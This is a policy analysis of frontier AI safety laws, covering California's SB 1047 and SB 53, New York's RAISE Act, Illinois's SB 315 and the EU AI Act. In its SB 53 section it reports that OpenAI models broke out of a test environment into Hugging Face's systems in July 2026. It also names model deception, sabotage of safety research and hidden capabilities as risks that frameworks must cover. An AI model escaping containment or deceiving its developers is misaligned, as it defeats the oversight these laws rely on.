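### What a developer had to do, and when

The bill would have required the developer, before training began, to protect the model against theft and misuse, including by highly skilled and well-funded attackers. The developer would also have needed the ability to shut down the training run and every copy of the model it controlled, and would have had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. It would not have had to shut down copies that other people had downloaded.

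The bill also required the developer to write a safety and security protocol before training. The protocol had to set out the company's protections, its testing procedure and the conditions under which it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the company had followed the protocol. The company would choose most of the content but then have to follow it. It would also have to publish a redacted copy, and the attorney general could demand the full version.

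The bill required the developer to assess, before using or releasing the finished model, whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. The developer also had to keep records that would let others repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add safeguards and make the model's actions traceable. The bill prohibited the developer from using or releasing the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable such a harm.

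These rules would have applied to any use of a model beyond training, reasonable evaluation and legal compliance. A company that used a new model to work on its own software would have had to follow them, perhaps months before releasing the model to the public. The bill therefore covered much of internal deployment, which a licence required only for release would not cover.

The bill required a senior officer to sign a statement of compliance for the attorney general within 30 days of the model's first use or release, and every year after that. In the statement, the developer had to assess the harms the model might cause and the risk that the protocol would fail to prevent them. The bill also required the developer, from 2026, to hire an outside auditor each year and publish a redacted version of the report.

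Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the attorney general. Incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights, and a critical failure of controls, as long as the event demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. Nobody had to be hurt, so the duty covered near misses. (Wiener has since claimed that the bill would have covered the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face.)

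The bill would also have required companies that rent out computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second to identify any customer using enough computing power to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down that customer's work. At its theoretical maximum speed, a cluster of that size would take about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations.

### Penalties and action before harm

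The bill would have let the attorney general fine a developer only if its violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, those maximums are $10 million and $30 million, which are small next to a critical harm of $500 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages, including punitive damages. The threat of damages would have deterred developers more, but no developer could have paid them in full after the largest catastrophes.

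Before any harm occurred, the attorney general's main power was to ask a court for an injunction against any violation of the bill. Nathan Calvin, who worked for one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongs that threaten irreparable injury. That is a demanding standard, though a real prospect of mass casualties would presumably meet it.

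A bigger obstacle was that the attorney general might not have found out in time. The developer had to submit its protocol before training, but it did not have to announce a release or submit its test results beforehand. Its first statement of compliance could arrive 30 days after the model's public release. A warning would probably have had to come from an employee, so the bill's whistleblower protections were more important than they look. They covered employees who reported an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if their employer had broken no law.

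### Was it a licensing law?

SB 1047 would have let developers release a model without anyone's approval, though people often describe it as a licensing bill. If the attorney general thought a release too dangerous, the state would have had to persuade a judge. In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) rejected licensing and government pre-clearance as too invasive, and pointed out that Sam Altman had recommended that approach.

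An earlier draft came closer to licensing. From 2028, it would have required developers to get a certificate of compliance from an accredited private auditor before using or releasing a model. The auditor would have certified that the company followed the rules, not that the model was safe, but releasing a model without the certificate would have been unlawful. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) reviewed this draft in June and correctly wrote that the bill did not create a "state-sponsored licensing regime". The legislature removed the certificate requirement in July and kept the yearly audit.

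The final bill still went much further than requiring transparency, because it would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk even if the developer had disclosed the danger. The developer would have judged the risk first, and a court could later have decided that the judgement was wrong. The bill is therefore best described as a mandatory safety standard that developers would have applied to themselves.

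The standard was vague. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* explains an unreasonable risk as one "that a reasonable person would not find reasonable", which gives engineers little guidance. To judge whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of its protocol, how faithfully it followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks. If protocols were weak across the industry, the comparison with similar developers could have protected careless companies.

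### What changed in August 2024

Wiener amended the bill substantially in August, largely in response to companies and open-source developers. This table compares the final text with the draft of 3 July, the last version before those changes.

| Subject | Draft of 3 July | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | New Frontier Model Division, under a five-member board | Existing Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member board approving its rules |
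| Standard for the protocol | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care" |
| Fines | For any violation from 2026 | Only for violations that cause harm or pose an imminent risk |
| Injunctions | Only after harm or at imminent risk; could order shutdown or deletion | For any violation; no mention of shutdown or deletion |
| Compliance document | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement without that penalty |
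| Safety protocol | Filed with the Division | Published with redactions |
| Yearly audits | From 2028 | From 2026, under binding rules for auditors |
| Fine-tuned models | 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, and a cost above $10 million |

The Frontier Model Division would have written safety guidance, reviewed developers' certifications, advised the attorney general on violations and published anonymised incident reports. It would have had no power to approve or refuse a model, so the bill was not a licensing bill even before the Division was removed. But the removal would have left the state without the body most likely to develop technical expertise. The final text also made no one else responsible for publishing the incident reports. The attorney general would still have received them, but other developers might not have learned from them.

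The main legal standard had already been weakening for months. An early draft let a developer avoid many duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that a model had a hazardous capability, and a later draft changed this to "reasonable assurance", according to LegiPlex. Reasonable assurance then became the test for the safety protocol. Under the July draft, it did not mean full or practical certainty, but a developer still needed grounds for believing that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk. If nobody knew how to provide such grounds, a developer arguably could not begin training.

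Reasonable care, the ordinary standard of negligence law, concerns what the developer did. A developer that took every sensible precaution could meet it even if the precautions were not good enough. The change did not soften the ban on release, however. The final text prohibited using or releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, even if the developer had been careful. But the risk had to be that the model "will" cause or materially enable critical harm, where the July draft used "can".

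Many of the amendments followed a letter of 23 July, in which Anthropic (2024) offered to support the bill if the legislature changed it. Anthropic wanted developers to write and publish safety protocols without the state prescribing their content. Under its proposal, the state would act before harm mainly against companies that had no protocol or lied about it, and against imminent catastrophic risks. After a catastrophe, a developer whose poor protocol had contributed to it would share the liability. The company argued that AI safety was too young a field for officials to know which measures worked, and said it had found its own safety policy ambiguous in many places when first applying it to a product launch.

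Such uncertainty is a good reason not to write detailed rules, but Anthropic proposed to rely on liability for catastrophes, the harms that liability deters least well. The final bill adopted only some of Anthropic's suggestions. For example, it kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but was not certain. It still worried about injunctions before harm, and it thought that prescriptive rules might make more sense in as little as two or three years. By 2026 it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases.

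### The debate over the bill

The bill's best-known supporters were three leading AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. Their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation". They noted that it relied on companies' own assessments and did not impose strict liability. The largest developers had already promised to take many of the same measures, and the $100 million minimum excluded all but the largest start-ups. They also argued that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. That argument is fair as applied to liability, since companies would owe no damages for disasters that cannot happen, but they would still have had to pay for the audits and paperwork.

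Eight Democratic members of Congress from California, led by Zoe Lofgren, urged Newsom to veto the bill on 15 August. In their letter, quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024), they objected that the bill was "skewed toward addressing extreme misuse scenarios and hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored demonstrable risks such as misinformation and deepfakes. They added that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were still at a very early stage. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "ill-informed", according to KQED's *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom’s Desk as ‘Ill-Informed’* (2024).

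Wiener had already answered similar objections from Lofgren. He said the bill addressed concrete dangers, such as new pathogens and attacks on the electricity grid, while other California bills dealt with deepfakes and discrimination. He conceded that standards were still developing, but thought a legislature that waited for them to become completely clear would never act.

Later events have supported Wiener's view that the risks were not hypothetical. By 2026 the federal government was restricting models because of their hacking abilities. The argument that tests were immature has held up better, since the government and Anthropic could not agree that year on whether a single bypass of Fable 5's safeguards mattered.

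After the August amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) welcomed the whistleblower protections and public reporting but still opposed the bill. They preferred to prevent biological and chemical attacks through federal control of the physical tools an attacker would need. Such controls are useful whatever AI can do, but they would not stop a cyberattack. They also warned that developers could publish models in another state and Californians could still download them. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. This rule would have bound the large American companies, but not a foreign laboratory with no business in the state.

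The most difficult dispute was about open-source models. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, told Roll Call that a developer could do the proper tests and still be liable after someone else modified its model for a harmful use. The bill reduced this problem by excluding harm that the original model had not materially enabled, but a developer that expected others to remove the safeguards would still have had to take that into account before publishing. This would have made little difference for most models, but it might have prevented the publication of a model able to help with a biological weapon. A ban on release is most valuable in that case because nobody can recall the weights after publication.

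Business groups had broader objections. NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, and its co-signatories argued that the bill wrongly regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) predicted less innovation and investment and a weaker American lead. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that the requirements were premature and would duplicate federal efforts. One such effort ended less than four months after the veto, when President Trump revoked Biden's reporting order.

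### Newsom's reasons for the veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur before taking action", and he accepted that California might need to act without Congress. He objected to the bill's approach.

Newsom's main criticism was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be equally or more dangerous. This is a weakness, particularly since distillation can give a small model much of a large one's ability. But the bill used size only to decide which developers had to run tests, and the ban on releasing a covered model depended on its risk. Newsom suggested evaluating risk regardless of size, but this would mean testing many harmless models, and developers cannot test a model before training it.

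Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, doubts that Newsom would have signed a broader bill, even though that was the obvious remedy if SB 1047 covered too little. Newsom had earlier worried about a chilling effect on small developers. Mowshowitz suspects that industry lobbying or political ambition better explains the veto, though he has no direct evidence of either. He also quotes the journalist Kelsey Piper, who argued for treating the most expensive models differently, partly to keep it easy for start-ups to enter the market. The fixed $100 million minimum served that purpose, but it would also have prevented officials from extending the law to cheap but dangerous models.

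Newsom also complained that the bill ignored where a system was deployed and whether it was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. He wrote that it applied stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. This criticism makes sense for harms that depend on the setting, because a model that sometimes invents facts is far more dangerous in a hospital than in a video game.

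The argument for regulating by use is much less persuasive for deliberate misuse, because the attacker chooses the setting. Mowshowitz replies that a capable general-purpose model can quickly be put to any use once it is public, and that nobody can enforce restrictions on a model whose weights anyone can download. The bill placed no duties on a shop that used a covered model to answer customers' questions, and rules based on use might burden such businesses more. Dean Ball, a policy writer whom Mowshowitz quotes, pointed out that one of Newsom's orders already required would-be state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI.

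Newsom also warned that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". Most safety laws are partial, and any partial law could do this. In Wiener's view, the veto left the companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", which is hardly safer than a partial law. The warning has more force against the bill's system of self-assessment and audits, which Newsom did not mention. Developers would have assessed their own models, and auditors would have checked whether they had followed the rules, so people might have taken a clean audit as proof that a model was safe. Developers would have sent the attorney general their own estimates of how their protocols might fail, but the bill did not require anyone to publish them.

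Newsom's last objection was that regulation must be based on empirical evidence and an analysis of how AI's capabilities were developing. He cited guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing and risk studies by his own agencies. In 2025, however, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a warning that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared if capabilities advanced suddenly.

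SB 1047 would also have produced some of the evidence Newsom wanted. Developers would have had to keep repeatable test records, report near misses and open their safety practices to auditors. Newsom could reasonably have thought the evidence too thin to justify a ban on release, but that was not a reason to reject the reporting and testing. But he had to sign or veto the whole bill. After the veto, he convened a group of academics and industry experts to recommend another approach, and California took up several of the bill's stronger ideas again in late 2026.

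## California's SB 53, the transparency law of 2025

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom asked three people to lead a study of how California should govern frontier AI: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their group published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. On 29 September Newsom signed SB 53, which Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes as the first American law on frontier AI. The law follows much of the report's reasoning and omits SB 1047's ban on dangerous releases.

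### Disclosure as a source of evidence

The report took no position on any bill. Bommasani and colleagues found that the industry had no settled norms for transparency and disclosed little about important matters, including how it tested models before release. They recommended evidence-generating policy, meaning rules that produce some of the information later rules will need.

The group calls its approach "trust but verify". The state trusts companies to design their own precautions, because they know their models best, but requires them to disclose what they have done. Independent evaluators, whistleblowers and incident reports then help others check those disclosures. *SB 53* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, recounts that the group compared this with the history of the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and lung cancer.

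*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), presents SB 53 as a way for lawmakers to avoid both acting on weak evidence and waiting too long. A disclosure law lets them start with something modest and learn from it.

The plan works only if there is time to use the evidence. Tobacco kills slowly enough that even a late disclosure can save many lives. But if a company disclosed a dangerous biological capability on the day it published a model's weights, nobody would have time to respond. People who hold the single-try view could therefore support SB 53 as a first step, but not as protection against the failures they fear most.

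Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, already had a smaller bill before the legislature, covering whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, on 9 July 2025, he announced amendments that added transparency duties based on the report. The law took effect on 1 January 2026.

### What developers must disclose

The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things in that incident:

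- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escape the control of its developer or user.

The second item in the definition arguably excludes an attack on a power grid in which a criminal directs a model through each step, because the criminal's direction could count as human oversight. SB 1047 would have covered a model that gave precise instructions for such an attack.

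A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties apply only to large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold almost nothing would be exempt from those duties, however capable its model.

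A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework describing its approach to ten subjects. The most important are the capability thresholds at which a model might pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards the company applies at each threshold, how it reviews both before release or extensive internal use, and how it uses outside assessors. The framework must also cover industry standards, updates to the framework, the security of unreleased model weights, the response to critical safety incidents, internal governance, and risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The law does not specify the thresholds or safeguards.

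Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. For smaller developers, the report contains little about safety. It gives the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions on them, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can include this information in the system card, the technical document companies already tend to publish with a new model. They may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material, but must describe what they removed and why, and keep the original for five years.

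SB 53's public disclosures would not tell the public about a model that a company uses only internally. But large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company chooses. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. The Act gives the office no power to demand the full assessment or test the model.

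The state therefore depends heavily on employees to tell it when a summary is misleading. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report.

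SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who learned that the company had hidden a test result would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report lawbreaking but not necessarily those who report a danger that breaks no law. SB 53 also omits the safe harbour suggested in the report, which would protect outside evaluators from legal action for testing a model.

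### How a company's promise becomes enforceable

Before SB 53, a developer could publish a safety framework and later ignore it without breaking any law written to prevent this. The Act requires a large frontier developer to follow its own framework, and the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies to missing or deficient documents, unreported incidents and misleading statements. The attorney general does not have to show that the violation hurt anyone.

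SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that published no transparency report would break the law but would face no fine under it.

The penalties are small relative to a large developer's revenue. Gallagher notes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic was reportedly nearing annualised revenue of $20 billion in early 2026. At that rate, the company would earn the maximum penalty for one violation, $1 million, in about 26 minutes. Suppose a developer had promised the $200 million precaution from the earlier worked example and then skipped it. Even if a court found a hundred separate violations, the developer would pay at most $100 million, half of what it saved. Bad publicity might cost it more than the penalties, and so might a later negligence suit that cited the broken promise as evidence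 of carelessness.

A company can reduce its legal risk further by promising less. For example, one framework might commit its developer not to release any model that scores above 30% on a particular test of help with biological weapons, while another commits its developer only to "consider appropriate safeguards in light of the risks and benefits". If the first company released a model that scored 35%, the attorney general would need little more than the test result to seek a penalty. The second company could release the same model, say that it had considered the safeguards, and face little risk of a penalty.

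A framework must meet some minimum, because the attorney general can penalise a document that does not comply with the Act. A framework that left out one of the ten subjects would presumably fail. It is much less clear how much detail each subject needs, and Singer and colleagues list this among the choices California still has to make.

Anthropic's behaviour suggests that the incentive exists. Citing findings by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, Gallagher reports that the company published a Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect, to satisfy the law. The framework defined levels of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them. Anthropic's more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained separate and voluntary. In February 2026 the company removed that policy's core commitment to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds.

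SB 53 probably did not cause that second change. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, blamed competitors who were "blazing ahead", and Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Those pressures existed while the policy was voluntary, but a legal penalty adds to them and gives a company's lawyers a reason to object to any number in its policy.

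A company that keeps its detailed promises in a separate, voluntary policy could still violate SB 53 by falsely claiming to follow that policy. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, but exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

A company may also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It could therefore drop a threshold, release a model that exceeds it, and explain the change several weeks later. Outsiders would at least learn of the change, which they might not have without the law.

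Dean Ball, the policy writer who also commented on Newsom's veto, sees the lack of fixed standards as a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to choose good ones. Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write technical standards but would not leave the task to the companies. Gallagher points instead to accounting, where an independent body writes the rules under a federal regulator. Ball's argument is a good reason to leave thresholds out of a statute, but not a reason to let companies choose the thresholds they have to meet.

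### What the late amendments changed

The bill became less strict between July 2025 and its passage. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes in an analysis of 11 September and attributed them to opponents' concerns. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups opposed it unless the legislature amended it. Anthropic supported it.

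Several of the amendments weakened enforcement. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed a requirement for yearly independent audits. The audits would not have begun until 2030, to give an auditing industry time to grow. Removing them therefore had no immediate effect, but it left the law without any mandatory outside check. The amendments also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and added the good-faith exemption to the ban on misleading statements.

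Other changes reduced what the public and the state would learn. Under the July bill, as the committee's analysis describes it, developers would have published their assessments of risk from internal use. They now send the state confidential summaries instead. The July bill would also have required a company that released a model despite a catastrophic risk to publish its reasons, and the final text has no such rule. The bill required safety plans "in specific detail", while the Act requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, which allows vaguer plans. The legislature also limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm. The theft of a model's weights, for example, now counts only if it leads to death or injury.

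The amendments also narrowed the law's scope by raising the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. They removed the attorney general's power to update by regulation which developers the law covers. Instead, the Department of Technology will recommend new definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and the legislature would have to pass them. The amendments also created the gap for attacks directed by people, since the July bill had covered a model's ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack".

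Some changes went against the companies. The final law lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries in the July bill to more than 50. The July analysis describes a duty to write, implement and publish a safety plan, and the Act adds "comply with" to that list.

### How SB 53 differs from SB 1047

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | More than 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
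| Before training | Safety protocol, security measures and ability to shut down | No separate duties |
| Release of a dangerous model | Unlawful if the risk is unreasonable | Lawful if the developer discloses its assessment and follows its own framework |
| Internal use | Same ban as for release | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Outside audit | Yearly | None |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training cost, 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |
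| When a fine is possible | After harm, or at imminent risk | After any violation by a large developer |
| Injunction against a developer's violation | Yes | Not in the Act, except for retaliation against whistleblowers |

The third row shows the most important difference. Under SB 53, a developer that finds its model unreasonably dangerous may be free to publish the finding and release the model anyway, depending on what it promised. Fines are available before anyone is hurt, but the Act does not let the attorney general ask a court to stop a violation. A court order can matter far more than a $1 million fine to a company about to release a model.

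### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public allegation of a violation came less than six weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI explained in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that this was its first launch treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its risk thresholds. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but applied the classification anyway.

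The Midas Project argued that the classification should have triggered additional safeguards against a model deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The group said that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release and had therefore broken SB 53 by failing to follow its own framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

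OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were meant for models that combine high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, but it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. Nathan Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. He was not a neutral judge, because Encode had sponsored SB 53 with other groups under its earlier name, Encode Justice. However, Gallagher reports that two other outside commentators reached the same conclusion.

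If the case reached court, the two kinds of violation would probably have to be judged separately. The good-faith exemption covers only statements, so an honest and reasonable misreading could protect OpenAI from a penalty for saying that it had complied, but not from one for failing to follow the framework. A judge would have to decide what the framework required, and might give some weight to OpenAI's later explanation of what it had meant. The judge might also have to decide whether the Preparedness Framework is the document that SB 53 makes binding. Nolan treated the framework's commitments as legally binding in February, but called the framework voluntary in a later article.

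The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public enforcement action appears to have followed, so the public still does not know whether the state tried to decide who was right. The case nonetheless supports part of the argument for disclosure, because outsiders found the possible violation by comparing two documents that OpenAI had published, without a leak or a court order.

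The argument resumed in July, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said that the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The models were newer than GPT-5.3-Codex, so the breach does not prove that the older model had the same ability. Several experts went further in Nolan's July 2026 article on OpenAI's rogue models, arguing that the models might have reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

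This wording also left room for dispute. The framework's definition refers to exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston acknowledged that the exploits used in the breach might not qualify. OpenAI did not answer questions about whether the models had met the standard, but promised a technical report after a review. A promise to halt development is about as strong a commitment as a safety framework can contain, but it has little force if only the company decides when it applies.

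### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). The version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December follows SB 53 closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports that negotiators also removed an audit requirement after months of heavy industry influence. The law's main addition to California's model is an oversight office, which could give the state a permanent staff with some expertise in frontier AI.

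Illinois's SB 315 kept the audits and will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, the first such requirement in American law. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its maximum penalty is $3 million per violation, three times California's, according to Carahsoft's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

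An Illinois auditor will check whether a company followed its own standards. That would help in a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, because someone outside the company would have to check whether the safeguards were in place. But an audit would not strengthen a framework that promises very little. Gallagher expects an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance with its Frontier Compliance Framework, because the company designed it to be easy to meet. Audits could also make vague promises more attractive, since they make a company more likely to be caught breaking a precise one.

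The laws otherwise have nearly identical definitions and duties. Dunne (2026) thinks the three states coordinated them, with California supplying transparency, New York the oversight office and Illinois the audits. According to MultiState, OpenAI has endorsed using the shared approach as the basis for a national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". Large developers have reason to like this approach, because one framework can satisfy most of the duties in all three states.

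Support for the approach extends beyond the companies and safety groups. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws for the right-leaning American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Because the laws overlap so much, a duty in one state may also help another state enforce its own law. If an Illinois audit found that a developer had ignored the framework it also used in California, California's attorney general could use that finding to seek a penalty under SB 53, provided the office could obtain the audit.

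## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

Under the American state laws, developers choose their own safety thresholds and no official can refuse a release. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, gives a regulator more power over the most capable models, but developers still don't need approval before release. A separate part of the Act will require some AI products to have an outside body's certificate before sale. That part applies according to how people use the AI, regardless of the model's capability.

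### Conformity assessment for high-risk uses

High-risk uses include sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who can borrow money and identifying people remotely from their faces, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. AI that performs a safety function in a transport network or a surgical robot also counts. Computing power doesn't affect whether a use is high-risk, so these rules cover a small program that ranks CVs but may not cover a chatbot with exceptional hacking abilities.

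Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the check itself, as Compliance Kit's *Conformity Assessment (Article 43 EU AI Act)* explains. The main exception is biometric systems, such as facial recognition. Their providers can choose to assess themselves only if they have fully applied official technical standards. Otherwise, they must use a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has authorised.

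AI inside a regulated product falls under the law for that product, so an assessor who already examines a medical device will examine its AI too. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, confirms that adding AI does not automatically force a manufacturer to use an outside assessor. The manufacturer can still rely on official standards instead if the product's law allows it.

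When the law requires an outside assessment, the system works much like licensing, because selling without the certificate is illegal. Self-assessment is closer to SB 1047, under which developers would have judged their own compliance.

These rules do not apply yet. The Omnibus, adopted in July 2026, moved the start date for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The main reasons given were that the technical standards were late and that member states were slow to set up their authorities and assessment bodies. A system already on the market when the rules begin to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company could therefore launch a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 and keep selling it unchanged to private employers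 without ever assessing it.

The Omnibus also gives the Commission a small licensing role. The Commission's AI Office usually supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the Commission is responsible for any outside assessment those systems need. A frontier developer that sold a facial recognition service might therefore need the Commission's approval for the service, but not for the model behind it.

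### Which models carry systemic risk

The Omnibus did not change the timetable for general-purpose models, and their providers' duties have applied since August 2025. Providers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The European Commission's *Article 53* requires providers to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the models carry systemic risk.

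Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* gives the Act's definition of systemic risk. The risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread widely through the products built on the model. The law firm Steptoe explains that a model can be classed as posing systemic risk in two ways. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The Commission can also designate a model, including after a warning from its scientific panel. Designation could cover a distilled model that is highly capable but far below the computing threshold, while SB 53 would not cover such a model.

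The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example, which uses about 1.2 × 10^26 operations, would pass the EU threshold about a twelfth of the way through training. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. SB 53 has no similar requirement. Developers plan such runs well in advance, so the EU notice should usually arrive before training is far along.

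The developer may try to persuade the Commission that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The Commission publishes a list of the models in the category and can change the threshold as technology develops. It may need to do so because the experts who drafted the safety rules described below assumed the rules would bind only 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years.

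### The safety framework and the decision to release

Article 55 imposes four more duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The wording is general; the text, reproduced in RGPD's *Article 55*, requires evaluations to reflect "the state of the art" but lists no tests or pass marks.

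Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts led the drafting, and companies and civil society commented. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part for models with systemic risk.

Under this chapter, the developer writes a safety framework that explains how it will assess and control the risks. The developer's management must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy within five business days of approval.

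The framework must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. For each risk, the developer defines measurable capability levels, including at least one that the model has not reached. The developer also says which safeguards each level requires and estimates when its future models will pass the highest level reached so far.

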